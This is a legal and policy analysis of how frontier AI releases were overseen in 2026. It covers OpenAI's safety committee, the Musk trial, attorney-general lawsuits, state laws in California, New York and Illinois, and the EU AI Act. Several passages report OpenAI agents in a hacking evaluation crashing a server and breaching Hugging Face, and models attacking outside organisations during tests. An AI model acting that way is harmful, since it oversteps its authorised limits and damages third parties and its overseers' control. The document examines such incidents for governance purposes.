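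The trial lasted three weeks in the spring of 2026. On 18 May, after about two hours, the jury decided that Musk had missed a three-year time limit for suing. It did not rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its nonprofit origins, as Fortune (2026) explains. The jury's role was advisory, but Judge Gonzalez Rogers adopted its verdict the same day and dismissed Musk's claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

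Musk said he would appeal. The judge replied that an appeal might be difficult because whether Musk had sued within the time limit was a question of fact, and there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's finding, the Miami Herald reports. The status of the appeal is unconfirmed.

The verdict gives outsiders little help. The January ruling still suggests that large donors can get a case into court, but few people are large donors to an AI developer, and no judge has decided whether a donor could enforce a promise about safety tests. Musk's case was about OpenAI's structure, and the three-year time limit suits that kind of dispute better than one about a release. Three years is long enough to challenge a reorganisation that was reported in the newspapers, but a model released against the committee's advice would do its harm in weeks, and the public might never learn what the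 advice was.

People harmed by a model can still sue over their own injuries, as the Raines have done, and states can use consumer law, as Florida has. Neither kind of case requires the committee to use its veto.

### What the committee did in 2026

Musk's failed lawsuit produced the best public evidence about the committee. Kolter testified on 12 May that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models", and that on many other occasions the committee's requests for more data had delayed a model. He also said nobody had resisted when the committee used its authority. Not For Private Gain, which quotes the testimony, counts what he described as compliance with the committee's power to halt releases.

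Kolter described specific acts at a public trial, which is much stronger evidence than a general assurance that OpenAI takes safety seriously. Yet the public record doesn't show which models he meant, how long the delays lasted or what worried the committee. His words would fit a two-day delay to finish a report as well as a two-month delay to repair a dangerous model. The lack of resistance may mean that the company respects the committee, or that the committee has asked only for delays the company could easily accept.

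The safety committee's role in the year's two biggest release decisions is unknown. When OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level, Amelia Glaese, a vice-president who oversees safety work, and Saachi Jain explained the decision to reporters, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says upcoming model is so capable it requires stronger guardrails*. Jain also explained the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra in ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*. Neither article mentions the committee, which may have approved the first decision and demanded the second, or may have learned of both from management. If OpenAI disclosed that the committee had insisted on the cancellation, that would be good evidence that the arrangement works.

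On 27 June, before the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity by its agents to a hacking evaluation but advised that stopping the evaluation "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed its hacking evaluations three days later. Not For Private Gain lists these events and points out that nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the safety committee had heard about the earlier failures. OpenAI has said that the committee would oversee the investigation after the breach.

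The coalition rates OpenAI as "potentially noncompliant" with the mission-only rule because of incidents like this one. That rating goes further than the evidence, since directors who thought only of the mission could still misjudge a risk. The incidents do show a gap in the rule, because it binds directors while staff and executives decide whether to stop a test. The executives who reportedly answered staff warnings by citing the release schedule may not have been directors, so the rule may not have applied to them.

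Some of OpenAI's other promises were still outstanding in September. By late October 2026, the nonprofit had to have at least one more director who did not also sit on the company's board. In July OpenAI had added two directors, David Vélez and Robin Vince, to both boards. The company also still had to publish its first annual report on its progress towards the mission. It is unconfirmed whether OpenAI has since kept either promise.

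### What the attorneys general did in 2026

In September, Bonta announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face breach, and around the end of the month he served a subpoena, a legal demand for information, as part of a wider inquiry into OpenAI's cybersecurity incidents. He apparently did not act under the agreement. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) describes his action as enforcing developers' general duty not to carry out or enable cyberattacks, including during testing. He already had a right to quarterly meetings and timely information, so the subpoena suggests that he wanted more than OpenAI had to provide at those meetings.

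California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November. He alleges that OpenAI's poorly secured and monitored tests are a public nuisance (a danger to the community at large) and violate the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI surrender profits from the practices he calls risky. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appeared to single it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. The press accounts do not mention the 2025 agreement, and it is unconfirmed whether the complaint relies on it.

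He may prefer general law because a nuisance claim is about the danger itself, whereas to prove a breach of the mission-only rule he would have to show what directors were thinking. The general laws also apply directly to the company's tests, while much of the agreement concerns who sits on which board.

Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) gives the penalty Bonta seeks as $2,500 per violation. He refers to 80 known incidents, which would total $200,000 if each counted as one violation. If each of the more than 17,000 actions in the Hugging Face attack counted separately, the total would be about $42.5 million. Either amount would be trivial for a company of OpenAI's size. The order he requests, which would require OpenAI to monitor and isolate its tests, could affect the company's schedule much more.

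It is unconfirmed whether Delaware took any action in 2026. Jennings said in 2025 that her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom", as quoted in Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025).

### Access and speed against dependence

The best argument for an internal veto is that nobody outside OpenAI, not even an external evaluator, could match the committee's access. Kolter can attend the meetings where the company discusses a launch, and he can ask for data before the launch is public. The committee can also act in a day, whereas Bonta sued 118 days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, and Anthropic waited about six months for the main rulings on its supply-chain label. The committee can act on a concern alone, without the proof of lawbreaking that a court requires.

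An internal delay is also easier for a company to accept because it can happen in private, before anyone has announced a release date, which may be why Kolter met no resistance. But when delays are private, the public can't tell whether the committee is doing its job.

The first objection to the veto is that the committee's members have ties to the company. When the committee took its present form in September 2024, Kolter's colleagues on it were Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman, all of whom now sit on the boards of both the nonprofit and the company. D'Angelo runs Quora, whose Poe service is a major OpenAI customer. Not For Private Gain finds commercial ties to OpenAI or its market for six of the nonprofit's ten directors, including Vélez and Vince, whose companies are customers. The California agreement requires a majority of the company's directors to be independent, but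 the company's board decides who qualifies.

The nonprofit also has a financial interest, since it owns a stake in the company worth close to $200 billion. In March it planned to spend at least $1 billion on its charitable work over the following year. A delay that reduced OpenAI's value by 1% would cost the nonprofit nearly $2 billion on paper, about twice that planned spending. Committee members are not supposed to consider this, but they know that the nonprofit's grants depend on the company's success. The nonprofit will also receive extra shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years, which is about 17% a year. The coalition fears that this encourages haste, though a delay of a few weeks would hardly matter over 15 years.

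A lack of time and staff may constrain the committee more than a lack of money. Its members are part-time directors who oversee a company with thousands of employees, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone to help them. Bret Taylor testified at the Musk trial that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety", and described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization". A committee without its own staff has to rely on the company's account of the tests, much as the FAA relied on Boeing's account of MCAS.

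Robert Weissman, a critic of the restructuring, called the nonprofit's control "illusory" in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Kolter's testimony partly counters this claim, but the events of November 2023 support it. The board at the time used its greatest power when it dismissed Altman, but had to take him back within days after most of the staff threatened to leave. Delaying one model is a far smaller step, and employees are unlikely to resign over it. The committee's veto is probably most dependable for delays of days or weeks, and least dependable if stopping a model would endanger the company.

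The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, as Anthropic described it in 2023, have no financial stake in the company and can elect a growing share of its directors, eventually a majority. They therefore depend less on the company's success than OpenAI's directors do, but they cannot directly halt a release. They can only elect directors who might, and advise on the safety policy. A large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's rules without the trustees' consent. Because Anthropic has never been a charity, no attorney general supervises the trust on behalf of its beneficiaries, but shareholders who have held enough stock for long enough can ask a court to enforce its terms. It is unconfirmed whether Anthropic's stock market listing will change any of this.

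## California, New York and Illinois: holding a developer to its published rules

OpenAI's agreement with California's attorney general binds only OpenAI, but California, New York and Illinois have also passed laws that cover every large developer of frontier models. All three laws build on the safety frameworks that companies were already writing, by requiring large developers to publish a framework and follow it. But none of the laws sets a test that a model must pass, and a developer can still rewrite its framework.

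### What SB 53 requires

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53) in September 2025, and it took effect in 2026. It covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting later fine-tuning. Most of its duties fall on "large" developers, whose revenue, combined with their affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

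The law covers catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at thousands of casualties, so a framework built only on that definition could miss risks the law covers.

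SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to describe how the developer sets thresholds, chooses safeguards, uses outside evaluators and reviews the results before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company. The law does not specify what the thresholds should be or how long the tests should last. A framework under which the chief executive reads the results and then decides whether to proceed would cover the required topic of review.

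On or before the release date, the developer must also publish a report that summarises its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. A system card can serve as this report. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing a model card for it. Under SB 53, a developer that did the same with a covered model would break the law on launch day. But a developer that has finished only some of its tests can publish a summary of those, unless its own framework requires it to finish the rest.

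Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to alert a suitable authority if someone's life is in immediate danger. Loss of control counts as an incident only if it causes death or injury. Deception by a model counts only if the model uses it to get around the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and it materially increases catastrophic risk. OpenAI could plausibly argue that the Hugging Face breach met neither set of conditions. Newsom has since asked experts whether developers should have to report loss-of-control events more broadly, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*.

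SB 53 also protects employees whose job is to assess or manage these risks. A developer may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager about a substantial danger of catastrophe or a breach of the law. If an employee shows that such a report contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must accept anonymous reports and share them with their directors every quarter. If an executive worried about the schedule does not pass on an employee's warning, the employee could use this channel to reach the board, although it might take three months.

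Under California's SB 53, a large developer that breaks its own framework, misses a required report or publishes a misleading statement can owe up to $1 million per violation. That is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company large enough to owe it. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. The law does not mention court orders to stop a release, but it preserves remedies under other laws. The attorney general, who is already suing OpenAI under the Unfair Competition Law, might argue that ignoring a published framework is also unfair competition.

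### A framework weakened the day before a launch

Suppose a company's published framework requires an outside evaluator to test a model for four weeks before release. On 1 March 2027, after one week of testing, the company's managers change the requirement to one week, and they release the model the next day. SB 53 gives a large developer 30 days to publish a materially changed framework and its reasons for the change, so the managers have until 31 March. People could use the model for 29 days while the company's website still lists the four-week requirement.

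The release report, due on 2 March, limits this because it must describe the steps the company took to fulfil its framework. If the company claims in the report that it followed the framework, readers will assume that the evaluator had four weeks. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about compliance, except those a company makes reasonably and in good faith. Managers who changed the rule a day earlier would struggle to use that exception. They could instead report one week of testing and leave out the old rule. SB 53 does not mention omissions, although a court might find such a half-truth misleading.

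The attorney general could also argue that the old framework still applied on 2 March. SB 53 requires a developer to publish a framework and comply with it, and the four-week version was the only one the company had published. The company would answer that allowing 30 days to publish a change makes sense only if the change can take effect before it is published. The wording of the law supports either reading.

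A careful company would avoid both disputes by publishing the new framework and the reasons for it on 1 March. SB 53 would then give the attorney general no clear ground for objecting to the release, because it sets no standard for a good reason. A competitor's upcoming launch would be enough. SB 53 was already in force when Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause.

The publication requirement still makes a waiver harder to hide. Companies often leave changes out of their own accounts of a revision, as Zhu found, but they must publish the full text and a justification within 30 days. The Legislature could close the 30-day gap by letting a weaker framework take effect only when it is published. To stop a company from openly waiving a rule for a finished model, the Legislature would also have to keep the old rule in force for that model.

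Making frameworks binding may encourage companies to write vaguer ones. A promise of "appropriate" testing is hard to break, whereas a company that promises four weeks can owe a penalty for doing less. Whether OpenAI's pauses over GPT-6 Astra satisfied its framework, for example, is now a legal question as well as one of reputation, so OpenAI's lawyers may prefer a less specific rule next time.

### New York's ban on unreasonable risk

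In June 2025, New York's legislators passed a first, stronger version of the RAISE Act (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI safety and education act*, 2025). It would have barred a large developer from deploying a model if doing so "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, through a weapon of mass destruction or a crime that a model committed without meaningful human intervention. "Deploying" included the developer's own use of the model, except for development, testing and legal compliance.

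This would have been a release gate but not a licence, because the developer would have judged the risk itself without waiting for an official's approval. If the attorney general disagreed, she could have asked a court for an injunction and for penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The developer would also have had to record its tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, giving the court evidence to examine.

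The weak point was the word "unreasonable". Courts use similar standards in negligence cases, but usually after someone has suffered harm. A judge deciding whether to stop a launch due the following week would have had to interpret disputed test results in a few days, with no defined threshold. Even so, a company that had cut its tests to one week would have had trouble defending its judgement.

The ban never took effect. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025 after negotiating changes with legislators, and signed those changes on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Much of the new text comes from California's law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026).

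The amended version of the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. It no longer includes the ban, the injunctions or the duty to keep test records detailed enough for the tests to be repeated. The maximum penalties are $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. New York also copied the 30-day period for publishing a changed framework, so the company in the March example could do the same there.

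New York's law still differs from California's in some ways. Developers must report critical incidents within 72 hours, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services can write additional reporting rules, which could require companies to send it their frameworks. A large developer also may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement. Filing is formally a condition for release, but the statement lists the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts and contains nothing about the model's safety. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day.

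### Annual audits in Illinois

Under the California and New York laws, outsiders depend heavily on a developer's own account of whether it followed its framework, while Illinois will require an independent audit. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its framework and audit requirements begin a year later, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains.

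The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large developer to hire an independent auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the findings. The auditor can read unredacted documents, although the developer may require the auditor to do so on its premises and may restrict note-taking. The auditor reports whether the developer substantially complied with the law, including the duty to follow its own framework, and explains any material deviations. The auditor also assesses how much authority the developer gives the senior staff responsible for compliance. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy and send the redacted copy to the state.

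The auditor cannot delay a release, and the company does not have to wait for the audit. It could release a model on 10 January 2028, receive its first audit report on 31 December and publish it on 30 January 2029, more than a year after the launch. The auditor checks whether the company followed its own framework, so a company that follows a weak framework can get a clean report.

An audit would still make the rule change in the March example riskier for the company. The auditor would see when the managers changed the rule and could ask which version applied on the day of the release. If the auditor reported the release as a deviation, the attorney general would learn of it without investigating first. Managers who expect an auditor to ask about the change a year later may be less willing to make it.

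However, the company chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor who can't be paid for a favourable result can still hope to be hired again next year. Rif Saurous of the evaluator METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

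### What auditors gain in California

California does not require AI developers to hire auditors, but it regulates those who do the work through two bills Newsom signed on 9 September 2026. Assembly Bill 1405 requires anyone who audits an AI company's compliance with state law to register from 2029. Auditors may not review their own earlier work or assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, was responsible at the company for the subject of the audit. Senate Bill 813 creates a higher, voluntary tier of "independent verification organizations", which must show the state that they can assess AI risks.

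Auditors gain an official credential and a better argument for selling their services. Mondaq reports that if someone sues a company over harm from its model, an audit under SB 813 will be "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A court might treat the audit as evidence that the company took care, or count it against a company that ignored the auditor's warnings. That second possibility gives a developer in a hurry a reason not to commission an audit. Neither law lets an auditor enter a company uninvited or hold back a model's release.

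| Law | Condition before release | Who checks | Maximum penalty | Who may sue | Power to halt a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | Publish a risk report and follow the company's own framework | The developer; the state reviews incident reports | $1 million per violation | Attorney general (employees can sue over retaliation) | None stated |
| RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 (never took effect) | No unreasonable risk of critical harm | The developer; the attorney general can demand its safety protocol | $10 million, then $30 million | Attorney general | A court, by injunction |
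| RAISE Act as amended, from 2027 | As in California, plus a filed disclosure statement | The developer; a state office reviews incident reports | $1 million, then $3 million | Attorney general | None stated |
| SB 315, Illinois, with framework and audits from 2028 | As in New York | An independent auditor, once a year | $1 million, then $3 million | Attorney general | None stated |
| SB 813 and AB 1405, California | None | An auditor, if the company hires one | An auditor can lose its registration | The state can refer violations by auditors to the attorney general | None |

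### Disclosure or a licence

The main argument for disclosure is that little is known about how to test these models. A licensing office would need pass marks, but test results can be ambiguous, which is partly why Anthropic rewrote its own policy. Newsom made a similar argument when he vetoed a stricter California bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. R Street Institute's *California's AI Contradiction* quotes his view that regulation needs "empirical evidence and science", and accuses him of abandoning it since. The California Legislature also wanted to spare smaller companies behind the frontier. Mandatory reports would give a later legislature better evidence for setting pass marks.

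Critics of New York's bill feared that even its original version would slow innovation and divide national policy, according to TechRepublic's *RAISE Act*. Requiring a licence would increase both risks. Fifty state offices with different tests could delay a model far longer than the tests would take, and an understaffed office might approve models without examining them properly.

Supporters of outside checks distrust developers' own judgement. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, said the state can't expect companies to "grade [their] own homework", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. Daniel Didech, an Illinois legislator, compared SB 315 with the safeguards that governments built for cars, electricity and air travel, the Daily Herald reports. But SB 315 doesn't let an auditor block a release, whereas a new airliner needs certification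 before it carries passengers. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill, which would have been less likely if it had given auditors that power.

Disclosure could be more useful if reports were due ten working days before a launch instead of appearing with the model. Outside experts would then have time to point out a missing test. Companies would also see how thoroughly their rivals test, which they need to know before they can trust one another to keep testing.

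After the incidents of 2026, California's government moved closer to direct control. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) describes a November state report that proposes mandatory safety standards and independent testing "through all stages of model training, development, and deployment". CalMatters reports that the state might assign auditors itself, which would reduce the pressure Saurous described.

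Officials could also order an immediate shutdown if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, the order would apply while a court reviewed it, and officials would have to lift it once the danger had passed. That is a clearer condition for ending a halt than the federal government gave Anthropic in June. An unfinished test is not by itself an emergency, so the proposed standards would matter more than the shutdown power for an ordinary release. The plan is not law, but the Legislature returns on 7 December and the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to pursue it.

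### Enforcement and the federal threat

It is unconfirmed whether California has enforced SB 53 against anyone, or whether its November lawsuit against OpenAI includes a claim under that law. The New York and Illinois laws are not yet in force. The answers to the questions in the March example will therefore depend on how attorneys general and judges interpret the statutes in the first cases.

Congress could override all three laws. It was considering a block on state AI laws when New York passed its bill in June 2025, according to IAPP's *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk*. In March 2026 the Trump administration recommended that Congress let the federal government override state rules, Tech Jacks Solutions reports. The states kept legislating, and Davis Wright Tremaine considers their three laws a de facto national standard because developers of the most advanced models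 will operate in those states as well as elsewhere in the country.

Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who supports California's plan, has heard in Washington that a congressional override is "basically off the table" until the new Congress meets. In *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, he considers a court challenge the bigger risk. His report about Congress is hearsay, but his concern about the courts is reasonable, since xAI and the Justice Department have already joined forces against Colorado's AI law.

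SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it or where it strictly conflicts with a federal agency's contract with a developer. If a Pentagon contract required a developer to deliver a model on a date when the developer's own framework forbade its release, the developer could argue that SB 53 no longer required it to wait. Illinois would let developers follow a suitable federal law instead of its own, but only if that law also required independent audits at least as demanding as the state's.

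## The European Union: a risk decision required before a model is sold

The European Union goes further than California, New York and Illinois, which make large developers follow rules that the developers write themselves. Developers that have signed the EU's Code of Practice must decide that a model's risks are acceptable before they put it on the European market. The Code is voluntary, but it sets out a way to meet compulsory duties under the EU's AI Act. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce those duties since 2 August 2026.

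The EU has postponed its deadlines for "high-risk" AI systems, such as hiring tools, to December 2027 and August 2028. The rules for general-purpose models stayed on schedule, according to Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force*.

### Which models the AI Act covers

The Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", a risk of large-scale harm that comes with the most advanced capabilities. A model qualifies if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model meets this condition if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold, according to *Article 51* in the European Commission's online edition of the Act. The Commission can also add a model it considers equivalent, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists.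 The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks after a model meets the capability condition or the developer learns that it will, according to Hannes Snellman's *Art. 52 AI Act*.

*Article 55*, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, gives the developers of these models four duties:

- to evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including attempts to make it misbehave
- to assess and mitigate systemic risks from its development, sale or use
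- to record serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models
- to protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks

Article 55 does not state how low the risk must be before a developer may launch. A developer could argue that it had met its duty by assessing a risk and reducing it somewhat. The Code closes much of that gap for the companies that signed it.

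### From identifying a risk to launching the model

Samwald, Bengio and colleagues led the drafting of the Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, published in July 2025. A signatory must complete the chapter's full risk process at least once before putting a model on the market.

Every signatory starts by identifying risks. It must consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of human control over the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. It must also look for others, such as threats to public health, and write scenarios of how each harm could happen. OpenAI no longer tracks persuasion under its own framework, but as a signatory it must still consider manipulation.

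Next the developer analyses each risk. Its testers must be at least as good at drawing out the model's abilities as the people who might misuse it, and some testing must be open-ended, to catch behaviour that nobody predicted. The developer then estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, either as a number or in a word such as "moderate".

The developer compares the results with the acceptance criteria it wrote and justified in its safety framework. For the four listed risks, the criteria must include measurable capability thresholds, including at least one that the model has not reached. The developer must also add a safety margin, because the model may improve after the tests, the tests may have missed an ability, and attackers may get around the safeguards.

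Suppose a company requires stronger safeguards for any model that solves at least 50% of a set of hacking tasks, and its new model solves 44%. If users of its earlier models found ways to raise such scores by up to eight points, adding an eight-point margin would bring the new model to 52%, above the threshold. But the Code only requires an "appropriate" margin, so the company could choose three points instead and launch the model without the extra safeguards.

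The final step is a full release gate, because the developer may proceed only if it has determined that each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable. Otherwise it must withhold or restrict the model as necessary, add safeguards and go through the process again. The Code has no clause like OpenAI's that lets a company relax its safeguards when a rival launches without them. A company could try to write one into its acceptance criteria, but it would have to explain to the AI Office why a rival's conduct made its own model's risk acceptable.

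### When the reports are due

The developer explains its decision in a Model Report to the AI Office. The deadline in the first row comes from the Act, and the rest come from the Code.

| What the developer must do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Notify the Commission of the model | Two weeks after it meets the capability condition, or after the developer learns that it will |
| Approve its safety framework | Four weeks after that notification, and at least two weeks before the model goes on the market |
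| Give the AI Office the Model Report | By the time the model goes on the market |
| Give it the full report late, after an interim one | Up to 15 business days later, if the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith |
| Reassess the risk and update the report after deliberately making a material change to the model | Before the changed model goes on the market |
| Update the report on one of its most capable models | At least every six months, with some exceptions |

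The 15-day extension lets a developer postpone the full description of its tests, but it can't postpone the tests or the decision on whether the risks are acceptable. The developer must still send the AI Office an interim report "without delay". That report must already include a detailed justification of why the risks are acceptable, the safety margins, and an account of how the developer decided to proceed.

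The Code requires a developer to reassess an updated model if its capabilities or tendencies have changed materially, whatever the developer calls the new version. This rule addresses a weakness exposed when Boeing presented new software as an addition to an old system. The developer still makes the first judgement about whether a change is material.

A developer that changes its framework must send the AI Office an unredacted copy and the reasons for the change within five business days of approving it. It is less clear whether the two-week rule covers such changes or only the original framework. If it covers only the original, a company could weaken a threshold the day before a launch. The AI Office would find out within a week or so, and could object that the framework was no longer "state-of-the-art", which the Code requires it to be.

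### External evaluators and the two exceptions

Evaluators, whether they work for the developer or outside it, must have enough time to design, debug, run and analyse their tests. The Code gives "at least 20 business days" as an example of what is appropriate for most risks and methods. Because this is an example and not a minimum, a developer can argue that a familiar test needs less time. The evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less, even though Anthropic had signed the Code.

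A signatory must have independent external evaluators test the model, as well as testing it internally, with two exceptions, neither of which is running out of time. One exception applies if the signatory searched early, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. It must then count the missing evaluation as extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. A call of 20 business days followed by a test of the same length takes eight weeks, so a developer that starts looking a month before launch has not searched early enough.

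The other exception covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant light benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error, and the developer must not foresee any materially different way for it to cause harm. The exception allows minor gains in capability that do not materially increase the risk. It suits a smaller, cheaper version of an existing model, but not a new flagship that is clearly better at hacking.

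The choice of reference model is a weak point. The reference model must either have gone through the full process or have been on the market before the Code was published. GPT-4o, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all meet the second condition, although nobody had assessed them under the Code. A developer could not use one of them as a reference if it had reasonable grounds to believe that the model's risks were unacceptable. Small gains could also add up if each new model became the reference for the next.

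### Who decides that the risk is acceptable

The developer does. It doesn't need the AI Office's approval and doesn't have to wait for a reply to its report.

The Code describes an arrangement that is presumed adequate, but does not name who must make the decision. A board committee oversees the process, and the executives who run research or products manage the risks their work creates. Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, monitors how they do so and must not be responsible for research or products. An internal audit function or similar body then tells the board whether the process is adequate. SaferAI's low scores for executive risk officers suggest that this would be a real change for many developers. However, the arrangement does not give the risk officer a veto, and the head of product may be responsible for both the risk and the launch date.

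Lawyers at Latham & Watkins warned in *EU AI Act* that the Code's rules on company structure may conflict with how developers already assign responsibility. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published in October, focuses on four roles because "the need for clarification is greatest here", and offers developers a checklist.

### What the Commission can do

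Three articles of the Act set out the Commission's main powers. Under Article 91, it can demand documents and information. Under Article 92, the AI Office can conduct its own evaluation of a model if the information is insufficient or if it is investigating a systemic risk. It must first consult a board of the member states. Under Article 93, the Commission can request safeguards if such an evaluation raises serious concern. It can also request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model where this is necessary and appropriate.

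A developer that ignores one of these requests can be fined. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, the maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the maximum for any company with turnover above €500 million. The Commission must show that the developer acted intentionally or negligently.

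*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, sets out how the European Commission investigates and fines developers. The Commission can demand the same access to a model that the developer's own employees have, including its weights, and can make the developer switch off logs that would reveal what the testers are doing. Before imposing a fine, it must give the developer at least 21 days to respond to its preliminary findings. It has five years from the end of the misconduct to impose the fine, and each step in an investigation restarts that period, up to a limit of about ten years.

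The regulation's provision on urgent orders matters most for a release date. If there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest, and the evidence at first sight shows a breach of the Act, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings. The regulation rests on two provisions of the Act, about evaluations and fines, and a developer might challenge the power in court by arguing that these provisions let the Commission write procedures but not ban a product.

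### What it has done so far

The AI Office sent its first formal information requests on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. In some, it asked developers about security, external evaluations and monitoring after release. It sent others to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. The Commission did not name the recipients at first, but in October its technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic were among them. She also warned that competition could lead companies to launch products they had not tested enough, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*.

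Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that the requests alone do not prove a violation and that the Commission was reviewing the companies' replies by 11 October. The Commission is also building secure facilities to test models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). It is unconfirmed whether the Commission has since fined a developer of a general-purpose model or restricted a model under the Act.

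Both companies had disclosed that their models attacked other organisations during tests. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers a model still in testing. A Commission official told reporters that the Commission would apply the rules during testing only if a model escaped and affected the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* suggests that this broad reading of the Act could lead to the first legal disputes between the Commission and the companies. The Code is broader than the Act here because its signatories promise to assess risks throughout development.

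Arab48 reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral have signed the Code, and the European Commission says that most of the relevant developers have. A company that hasn't signed must still comply with Article 55. It has to show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance", which could involve a different kind of decision before release, and it can't cite the Code as evidence that those means are adequate.

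### An unfinished evaluation on launch day

Suppose a signatory plans to launch a new flagship model in Europe on 1 March 2027. It has finished its internal tests, but an external evaluator is testing the model's hacking ability from 15 February to 12 March. The company launches on schedule, when the external test is half done.

The company breaches the Code in the second step, the analysis, because it has not completed the required external evaluation. Neither exception applies, since the model is more capable than its predecessors and the company did find an evaluator. The third step is also flawed, because the company judged the risk acceptable without evidence it was supposed to have. The company could argue that ten days were enough for this test, which would be reasonable if the evaluator had finished a shorter test, but not if the evaluator was still working.

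The extension would let the company deliver its full report as late as 22 March. But the company has to explain in its interim report how external evaluators informed the decision, so to report honestly it would have to disclose the problem around launch day. Misleading the Commission could also be risky, because it can fine a company for giving misleading answers to an information request.

The Commission's quickest response would be an urgent order on or before 1 March. Before the launch, the Commission would know that the model existed, but probably not that the test was unfinished, unless the evaluator or an employee told it. It would also need evidence that the company had breached the Act, and breaking a voluntary code is not automatically a breach. The unfinished test would be good evidence that the company had not met its duty under Article 55 to evaluate the model, but the company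 could claim that its internal tests were sufficient.

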